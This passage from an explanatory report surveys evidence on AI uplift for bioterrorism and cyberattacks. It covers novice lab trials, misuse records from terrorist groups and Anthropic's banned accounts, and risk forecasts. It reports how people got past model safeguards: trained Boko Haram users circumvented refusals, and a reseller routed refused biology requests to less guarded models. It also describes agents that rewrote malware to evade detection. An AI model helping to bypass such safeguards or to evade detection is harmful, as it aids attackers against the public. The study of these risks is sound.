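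In the pooled analysis, AI made novices only an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. By comparison, if three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely, the whole sequence would become nearly three times as likely. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that AI helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the novices could manage without it, and gave no clear help with assembling DNA, where most people failed. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this result, because improving an easy step does little while a hard one remains.

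Over half of the control group, who had only the internet to learn from, learned to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge healthy cells from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was therefore a smaller barrier than expected at this step, but only nine of the 153 novices across both groups, or about one in seventeen, completed the whole sequence. That figure doesn't show how many people could make a virus at home, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a single project.

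### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026, complicates some readers' view that the result confirmed the protective role of tacit knowledge. Those readers pointed out that the novices failed even though the models contained a great deal of knowledge. For the reanalysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from RAND and the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

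The DNA task began with a choice of materials that needed no laboratory skill. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 produced the right result, or 21 per cent of the 56, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41 per cent.

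The people who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well in the lab even with good advice. Still, bad advice seems to have caused some of the failures that observers blamed on a lack of manual skill. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

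This matters for forecasting because a better model can correct bad advice even if the user becomes no more dexterous. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method still failed.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a practised person holds the equipment, which is hard to convey in text. During the trial, people who had AI came to think it less useful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

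### Tasks on a screen

The results were very different when novices worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, either with AI or without it.

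Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, about three and a half times as high. Their main finding, that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, is a ratio of odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the low end of that interval is a clear improvement, unlike in the laboratory. However, the written results depend on only ten people, so they are better evidence about these questions than about novices in general.

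AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which people scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. The researchers had given everyone working on that set the paper containing the key method, and they suspect that AI usually helped partly by finding such papers. Errors in the instructions and refusals by some models make the result for this set less reliable.

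One of the sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with other researchers. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, and many include images. For each question, the person must pick all the true statements and none of the false ones from several options, so guessing rarely works. OpenAI's o3 is the model mentioned in the first section that outperformed 94 per cent of experts on this test. It scored 43.8 per cent, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*.

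| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% |
| Novices with AI models of 2025 | 28% |
| o3 alone, 2025 | 44% |
| Newer models alone, as Hindustan Times reported in 2026 | 55–61% |

The novices narrowly beat the experts, but the comparison needs some care because the experts had less time, at 15 to 30 minutes per question. Extra time doesn't explain much of the result, though, since novices with the same extra time but no AI scored only 5 per cent. Scores can also come from different versions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the 107 questions that need no images and warns against treating its results as scores on the full test.

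The test also describes the problem, whereas someone working in a lab would first have to notice that something was wrong and describe it well enough to get help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

### Why novices did worse than the model they were using

A novice who copied o3's answers on the virology test would have scored about 44 per cent. The novices actually scored 28 per cent, even though they could also search the internet and compare several models. If they had a 5 per cent chance of being right whenever they used their own answer instead of the model's, a score of 28 per cent would mean they followed o3 on only about 60 per cent of the questions. For Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure is about 70 per cent.

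More than four-fifths of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But checking requires some way to recognise a correct answer, which the novices lacked. Even when they said they were completely certain, people with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, by contrast, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and those who followed its advice on DNA often ended up with the wrong materials. Deferring helps when the model's answer is better than the user's own, but beginners have little idea when that is the case.

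Poor use of the tool was also part of the problem. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could interpret images. An expert would know which details to mention and what to ask next.

This gap between what a model can do and what a beginner gets out of it provides some protection, but it may not last. People will get better at using models, and developers are building systems that prompt users for missing information, check their own work and carry out longer tasks with less supervision, which makes the results depend less on what the user knows.

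### Trials with newer models

A search in November 2026 found no completed laboratory trial that used models released in 2026, so the best evidence about hands-on uplift still concerns models from mid-2025.

In one newer trial, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, while others had only ordinary internet search. Each participant received a scenario, and in all but the nuclear one the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. That threshold is far below a catastrophe as defined here. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

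The test for "material uplift" was strict. The model had to help people both write a plan from scratch and improve an existing one, and each gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. The model met this threshold only for radiological plans, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. After Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, the model no longer met the threshold for radiological plans in a second round. Amazon was assessing its own product, though it published an unwelcome result. Radiological material doesn't spread from person to person, so even the radiological result has little bearing on the ceiling test.

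Experts may gain more than novices. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written task with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was judged fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. This gap is serious because most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled actors than about novices.

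### The floor and the ceiling

Most of these trials test whether beginners can reach a level that experts reached long ago. A tool can help more people reach a known level, or it can make something possible that nobody could do before. Amodei fears both. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he warns that experts, too, "may be enabled to commit even larger-scale destruction than they could before".

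The clearest example so far of AI extending what is possible in biology is harmless. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. They announced the work in September 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, they made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Some of the 16 reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on. One used a protein from a more distant relative, a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make.

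That last design is the best evidence that the ceiling moved. It is less clear how far it moved, because all 16 were close relatives of natural viruses and the natural virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, small even for a virus. About 94 per cent of the designs failed, and the researchers had to make and test every one to find those that worked. This fits Montague's argument that design cannot replace testing, although testing a virus in a dish of bacteria is far easier than testing how a disease would spread among people.

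Experts did all of this work. They chose the virus, gave the models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, extra training on thousands of its relatives, and ran the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model can do such work if it has good biological data. So data, judgement and laboratory skill were scarcer than computing power.

A tool that only experts can use fails the first section's ceiling test, which is about how much harm a newcomer could do. To change the risk in kind, the new ability would also have to reach people who could not have developed it themselves, perhaps through a chatbot that operates the design tool and a company that does the laboratory work. None of the trials here tested that combination.

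Performing better with a tool is also different from learning the skill. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial in which 573 management consultants did unfamiliar data-science tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the control group at answering technical questions. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while it is worn. If biology is similar, a company that cuts off a suspicious user also takes away most of that person's new ability, but someone with their own copy of an open-weight model would keep it.

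### Time, talent and motive

An eight-week trial is weak evidence about someone who persists for years, as Kaczynski did. When the Active Site trial ended, the AI group was further along than the internet group at nearly every step. With another six months, the AI group might have finished the work, or the internet group might have caught up.

Averages can also hide large effects on exceptional people. A group of 77 has only about a 7 per cent chance of including anyone whose talent is one in a thousand. If AI raised such a person's chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent and did nothing for anybody else, the population average would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no trial of this size could detect. Yet if most people fail with or without AI, the danger comes mainly from the few who might succeed. Hong and colleagues found no group that gained more than others when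 they divided participants by reasoning ability, earlier experience and other factors, but they could compare only broad groups on one task.

Trial volunteers may also differ from real attackers in motive. Those at Active Site were paid by the hour and worked openly, with safe materials at hand, yet 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A real attacker would have to find money, equipment and a hiding place, and might be more determined than a volunteer or much less so. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a one-page life history of an imaginary attacker to help them think like one, but role-play can't show how many people would want to attack or how many would give up.

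The models change faster than anyone can test them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who counted four new leading models during the study. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks the shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and he would like one about every six months.

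That schedule depends on developers being able to respond to a worrying trial result. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. But if a trial shows that an open-weight model gives novices substantial help, people will already have downloaded it.

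## What observed misuse shows

Trials can measure what volunteers manage to do with a tool, but they show little about who wants to do harm, which tools those people choose or how often they give up. Records of real misuse provide some of this information. They include interviews with former fighters, police and court documents, and AI companies' accounts of what banned customers were doing. In each case it helps to ask whether people did something they could not have done before or did something familiar faster, and whether those who gained were beginners or already capable.

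### Terrorism

In May 2026 a group of terrorism scholars argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but gives them little that is new. They reasoned from affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson's account of what an environment lets an animal do. What a tool offers depends on its user as well as its design. For example, a Swiss company made a cheap timer to remind motorists when their parking ran out, and in the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that it worked well in bombs. Users can also be wrong about what a tool does for them, like the people in the Active Site trial who trusted a chatbot and ordered the wrong DNA.

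The scholars condensed earlier checklists of what attracts terrorists to a technology into three criteria. *Capability* is what the technology can do and what terrorists believe it can do. *Availability* is how easily they can get it and use it. *Effect* includes both physical and psychological results, because terrorists want to frighten and persuade as well as destroy.

Generative AI does best on availability, because chatbots are cheap or free and easy to use, although only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025. On capability, the scholars accepted that it speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but they found little evidence of anyone using a chatbot to find a new method of attack. They were most doubtful about effect. More propaganda doesn't necessarily bring more recruits, because everyone else can publish more too and attention is limited. A religious movement may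 even lose authority if its followers learn that a machine writes its messages.

Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar, and V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist, reached a similar view two months later in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers and no dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that experiments with something else risks wasting money and exposing its members. Inexperienced attackers often fail because of stress or poor logistics, which better advice can't eliminate. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and about what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and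 have no supporters to lose.

Both arguments rest mainly on how terrorists treated earlier technologies. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial models before, during and after attacks. The group asked about captured equipment, faulty weapons, explosives and tactics, and reviewed afterwards what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and that AI had taught it that 20 could sometimes be enough. Another told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

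Both of Boko Haram's main factions had set up special AI units. Foreign jihadists had come to train commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Trained users could often get round a model's refusals, and ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that they had "successfully circumvented some safeguards". She did not test whether this would still work with the latest safeguards.

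Her findings count heavily against the belief that jihadists use AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. The paper that applied affordance theory had cited one specialist's impression that jihadists had no operational need for generative AI and so were not using it at all, but this group was.

This evidence does less to weaken the scholars' main claim. As HSToday notes, Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that AI made any attack possible. The former members described bigger explosions and better-coordinated small units, which other armed groups achieved long before chatbots existed. They may also have credited AI with lessons the group would have learned anyway from losing 60 men. Some were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group used AI only for conventional ones.

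The Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most in 2023 and 2024. AI models differed a lot between those periods, so it is hard to say what level of capability the former members were describing.

Ordinary Boko Haram fighters generally could not use the AI tools themselves. They passed questions up to commanders or to the AI unit, which sent answers back down. The leadership therefore rationed a product that almost anyone could open on a phone. The people who gained most already had a command structure, money for subscriptions and contacts abroad. This looks more like an existing armed group becoming more capable than like new people gaining the power to attack.

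### Small gains and more plots

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, terrorism analysts Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke expect AI to make the more likely kinds of terrorist activity only moderately worse. But they warn against dismissing such gains as small, because small efficiencies can compound into large effects. In the risk-chain model, for example, raising the chance of success at each of seven steps by a tenth nearly doubles the chance of completing a plot.

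They also describe how violent groups usually adopt a technology. The groups experiment clumsily at first, then refine their methods, then sharply increase their effective use of the technology, and finally contend with the authorities. If this pattern holds, unimpressive early use is a poor guide to later use. In June 2025 a magazine published by the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the phrase as a mistake. Its advice was shallow and included using a chatbot to think of business ideas, but the Islamic State's first drones were probably no more impressive.

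In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece for Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies tries to estimate how much better information could matter. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, for which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. Using two of the deadliest attacks on record as comparisons exaggerates what a typical attacker would gain. Even if AI turned every attack like Boston into one like Oklahoma City, the toll from each would be in the hundreds, which would be a terrible acceleration but would still fail the ceiling test.

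Lone attackers use these tools too. Law enforcement officials described the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Indian investigators say the main suspect in a Delhi bombing that November consulted YouTube and ChatGPT. Research described in Small Wars Journal found that documented plots involving commercial AI increased significantly during 2025.

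An increase of that kind is hard to interpret, because plotters will use chatbots more as everyone else does, and because the police have learned to look for chat logs. To find out whether AI makes plots more dangerous, researchers would have to compare plotters who used it with similar ones who did not, and nobody seems to have done this. The known plots may also be the less competent ones. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna and found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plan.

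Those logs became evidence against him, so the chatbot helped the police more than it helped him. Some extremists have noticed this risk. Broekaert and Clarke quote an Islamic State supporter who recommended models that run on a person's own computer, because they would not send questions to a company that might report the user.

### Cyberattacks

AI can do more of the work in computer crime than in any other kind of attack discussed here, because every step may be carried out in software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the authors' employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the account holders used AI to prepare for attacks. About 69 per cent used it to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.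 But the use of AI inside networks was growing, and it was the strongest marker of the most dangerous accounts.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the person's intentions and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

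Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise in serious offenders' share of banned accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 serious and 1,000 petty offenders use the service in each half-year, and that the company always catches 30 per cent of the petty ones. If it catches 15 per cent of the serious ones at first and 38 per cent later, their share of the banned accounts rises from 33 to 56 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The rising use of AI inside victims' networks is better evidence of a real shift, but the data come from the same banned accounts.

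A person's skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their account's risk score. The correlation was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so differences in skill explain only about 8 per cent of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that those who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most expert. But Claude itself graded each person's skill from their messages, and an expert who delegates everything might look much like a beginner who does the same.

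The most dangerous actor in the data was an experienced group that Anthropic suspected was state-sponsored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the group had run an espionage campaign and broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Unlike those accounts, it had built software around Claude that let the model explore networks, exploit weaknesses and collect data without waiting for instructions at each stage. People still chose the goals and directed the final removal of data.

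Spies have been stealing files from government computers for decades, and each part of that campaign was familiar, but the work now needed very few people. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had begun working the same way, partly because similar software was now free to download. If that is right, the first user's lead lasted less than a year, far shorter than it would have been if the methods had spread through gradually falling costs.

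The same document gives examples of what smaller operators can now do. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One of them broke into a software company and took data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models because it restricts what its strongest ones will do in cyber operations.

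Skilled groups also gained. A Russian espionage operation set up AI agents to detect when security products recognised its malware and then alter the malware until they no longer did. Normally a new detection slows the attacker down and gives defenders a rest. Anthropic thinks this advantage has now reversed, at least in theory. This weakens a particular kind of detection, not computer security as a whole, and defenders can also automate their work.

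The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses a simulated 32-step network attack to test how far a model can get on its own. A model that has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step and can't retry would complete all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, it would complete them more than half the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn an assistant that needs a skilled operator into one that a beginner could leave running. But the simulation tests only the model, and a real attacker also faces defenders who may notice the attack.

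It is much less clear whether losses have risen with capability. In its documents, Anthropic counts accounts, techniques and victims but not total losses, and losses could rise for many reasons. The scholars who wrote about affordance theory judged in May 2026 that criminals' use of AI had not yet significantly disrupted the business of cybercrime. They also noted that nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, 17 years after President Obama warned of terrorists attacking with "a few key strokes".

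Cyberattacks are still the best evidence that wider access has changed who can do what. Individuals can run campaigns that used to take a well-staffed organisation, and some of them are as hard to deter as any other anonymous criminal. But to pass the ceiling test, a cyberattack would have to kill very large numbers of people, for example by disabling power and water over a wide area for a long time. The stolen passenger records and ransom demands in these cases are far less serious than that.

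### Weapons and laboratories

In other fields, software is only part of the task. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. One copy wrote the code, another did research and a third checked the code. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

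This case supports the argument that AI can replace accomplices, and it shows how AI can shorten the time between a failure and the next attempt. But the group already had the hardware and some expertise, as did the others that Anthropic caught developing weapons software. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

The same document presents five cases from biology. Anthropic believes that no company had published evidence of this kind before.

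| Who used Claude | What they used it for |
|---|---|
| Virologists with a state-sponsored grant, through a reseller | Work on giving the chikungunya virus new properties |
| A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service | Several weeks of planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals |
| A reseller with about a dozen customers | A full grant application, drafted in about an hour, on how a poxvirus could evade immunity |
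| A state-supported researcher | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones that paralyse or relieve pain |
| A researcher working for a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer, with progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague |

All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, however, Andrew Weber, a fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the document before publication, calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He may be right about some of them. Three of the five had state backing, and hiding a toxin's identity in a progress report is odd behaviour for someone developing a medicine. But legitimate laboratories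 also study how bird flu might adapt to mammals, to prepare vaccines, and a scientist might use a reseller because Anthropic does not serve their country.

Weapons work would be hard to tell from legitimate research even with excellent detection. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them are working on weapons. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce about 1,000 innocent suspects, a hundred for each guilty one. Investigators would then have to judge intentions from fragments of technical work. McPhillips reported for CNN that Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be a concern. That figure measures how often the company had to make such judgements, not how many weapons programmes exist.

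Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London and a critic of the "deskilling" idea, thinks the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. She says AI amplifies their existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it, according to the Romanian news site Digi24, which cites an article in The Guardian. The five cases fit her view because all involved scientists and most of the tasks were ones scientists already do, such as planning experiments and writing grant applications. The system for designing new toxins is closest to something new, but there is no public evidence that anyone made any of the toxins it designed.

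Making experts more capable would count as acceleration under the actors test, though it could still extend the limits of what specialists can do. Earlier test results are also becoming less reassuring. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this with certainty about its current models.

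None of the five cases involved a beginner, but this is only weak evidence that beginners gain little. Anthropic's filters on its earlier models mainly blocked questions that might help a novice recreate a known weapon, and were less strict about advanced research. Experts could therefore get further before anyone stopped them, so they were more likely to appear in a collection of notable cases. Novices may have given up or gone elsewhere after a refusal.

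One case outside Anthropic's records involves people with less relevant training. In 2025 the Indian police investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about ricin, a poison. It isn't clear whether the answers helped, and the suspects never used the poison on anyone. Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, told The Guardian that materials are a bigger obstacle than advice, as they are for nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker for toxins and diseases that occur in nature, because governments can't secure them as they can uranium.

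The safeguards partly worked. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models. In the chikungunya case, when Claude refused requests, the reseller sent them to models with looser safeguards. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that "We are only as strong as the weakest one," drawing the same lesson from Boko Haram.

### Misuse that nobody sees

Most of the detailed evidence on computer crime and biology comes from one company, Anthropic. It chose which cases to publish, rated their seriousness and withheld many details for good reasons, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. It has an interest in appearing vigilant and in making its products seem powerful. It also published things that embarrass it, including attacks its safeguards failed to stop, which makes the accounts more credible. But its customers may not be typical of people who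 misuse AI, and the most careful offenders probably avoid a company known to look for them.

Much of the rest leaves no record. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, according to CSIS. Most are weaker than the leading commercial systems, but Fishman argues that a terrorist who doesn't mind being imprecise may not need the best. Governments also keep many foiled plots secret. Broekaert and Clarke therefore think the small number of documented cases reflects how little researchers can see.

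Undetected misuse isn't necessarily worse than the misuse we know about. It includes not only competent plotters but also people who ask a chatbot about poisons and then lose interest, who probably far outnumber them. Counting these people would make AI look less dangerous per user.

As far as anyone knows, no one has used AI to cause a catastrophe, but this record is much shorter than the one since the Tokyo attack. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. If the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack had been 15 per cent in each of those years, there would still have been about an even chance of seeing none. The models have also improved so much that the first two or three years provide little evidence about the risk from current ones.

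Failed and abandoned attempts are much more common than catastrophes, so researchers could learn more from them if they had access to the records. Rebecca Hersman, who has criticised the focus on lone terrorists using viruses, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and academics each hold part of the evidence and have no safe way to combine it. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share it. Analysts could then check how far novices got and whether they stopped because of a refusal, a missing material or a failed experiment.

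## What experts and forecasters estimate

Attacks that start epidemics have been too rare to calculate the risk from past cases, so estimates rely on indirect evidence and judgement. Two studies from 2025 estimated that AI could multiply the risk of human-caused epidemics by about seven and by five, respectively, in both cases only if it reaches certain capabilities.

### An estimate for lone attackers

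In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate how many deaths to expect if a trial showed that AI helps beginners in the laboratory. He works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He considers a single scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years, which is far below the toll of a severe pandemic. The scenario excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on weapons, and the anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't pass from person to person.

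Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to improve their chances. He leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests reading his totals as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable.

His model multiplies six quantities:

- A, the number of people of a given type
- L, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
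- O, the share of those who would get through without anyone catching or stopping them
- R, the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- E, the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic
- D, the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups, both for today and for a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It crosses the second if it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. He treats both as future capabilities and assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. The Active Site trial found no clear benefit on its main measure, so there is no evidence that mid-2025 models had crossed the first threshold.

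| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would get through | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Arrows show what changes in the AI scenario. E is 20 per cent and D is 2.5 million deaths in both. (Righetti's own table labels O as the share whom someone would catch or stop, but his totals fit much better if it is the share who get through.)

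The number of people who could engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to about 1.0 per cent. These estimates come from simulations that draw each quantity at random from a range, so multiplying the rounded figures in the table gives only roughly the same results.

Risk rises more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. He estimates that a capable biologist with a doctorate is today ten times as likely to try as a capable science graduate. In the AI scenario he doubles the graduates' rate, which brings it to a fifth of the biologists'. By the rounded figures, the risk would rise nearly eightfold with that doubling and less than fivefold without it.

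Amodei expects the opposite, that newcomers will be more dangerous on average than today's experts. The two men are measuring slightly different things, since R is the chance that someone tries to make a virus, and a biologist who wants to kill is more likely than an engineer to think of that method. But the value chosen for R has a large effect on the result. If everyone capable in the AI scenario were as likely to try as the biologists, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 8 or 9 per cent.

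In the rounded figures, biologists with doctorates account for about 70 per cent of the expected attacks today but less than 20 per cent in the AI scenario. Sandberg and Nelson found the same crossover in who poses the danger when a risk chain gets shorter.

### How wide the ranges are

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central figures, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

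| | Today | With both AI thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' figures are mostly a little lower than his. They are a useful check for obvious mistakes, but people who have just read a detailed argument for one number tend to stay near it. (The summary on GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* web page gives 0.1 and 0.6 per cent as the study's own result, although in the full text those are the reviewers' figures.)

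Righetti's range for the AI scenario runs from one epidemic in nearly 700 years to one in eight years. It overlaps with his range for today, the top of which is above the central figure for the AI scenario. The overlap doesn't mean the risk might fall, because the same unknowns, such as how many people would try, affect both estimates. If one of them is a tenth of what he thinks, both estimates shrink together. His estimate of the ratio is therefore more reliable than his estimate of either level.

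Righetti's central figure for deaths also understates what a decision-maker should plan for, because the high values in his very lopsided range pull the average far above the middle. If his uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the average for the AI scenario is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the central figure. Even the central figures imply about 12,000 extra deaths, which he values at around $100 billion. He notes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, his central figure would rise to 50,000 deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

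Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought no single barrier stops every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. But Montague thinks one step is so hard that lone actors can't get past it. They disagree mostly about what Righetti calls E, the chance of an attack taking off. If E were one in 10,000 rather than one in five, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be 2,000 times lower, and an increase in the number of capable people would hardly matter. However, Montague's argument was about organisms that are new to science, while Righetti's main scenario uses known ones, so the dispute is largely about how well health services would contain a disease they recognised.

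### What a larger panel thought

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, specifically for 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes it in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* as the largest so far of expert views on the subject.

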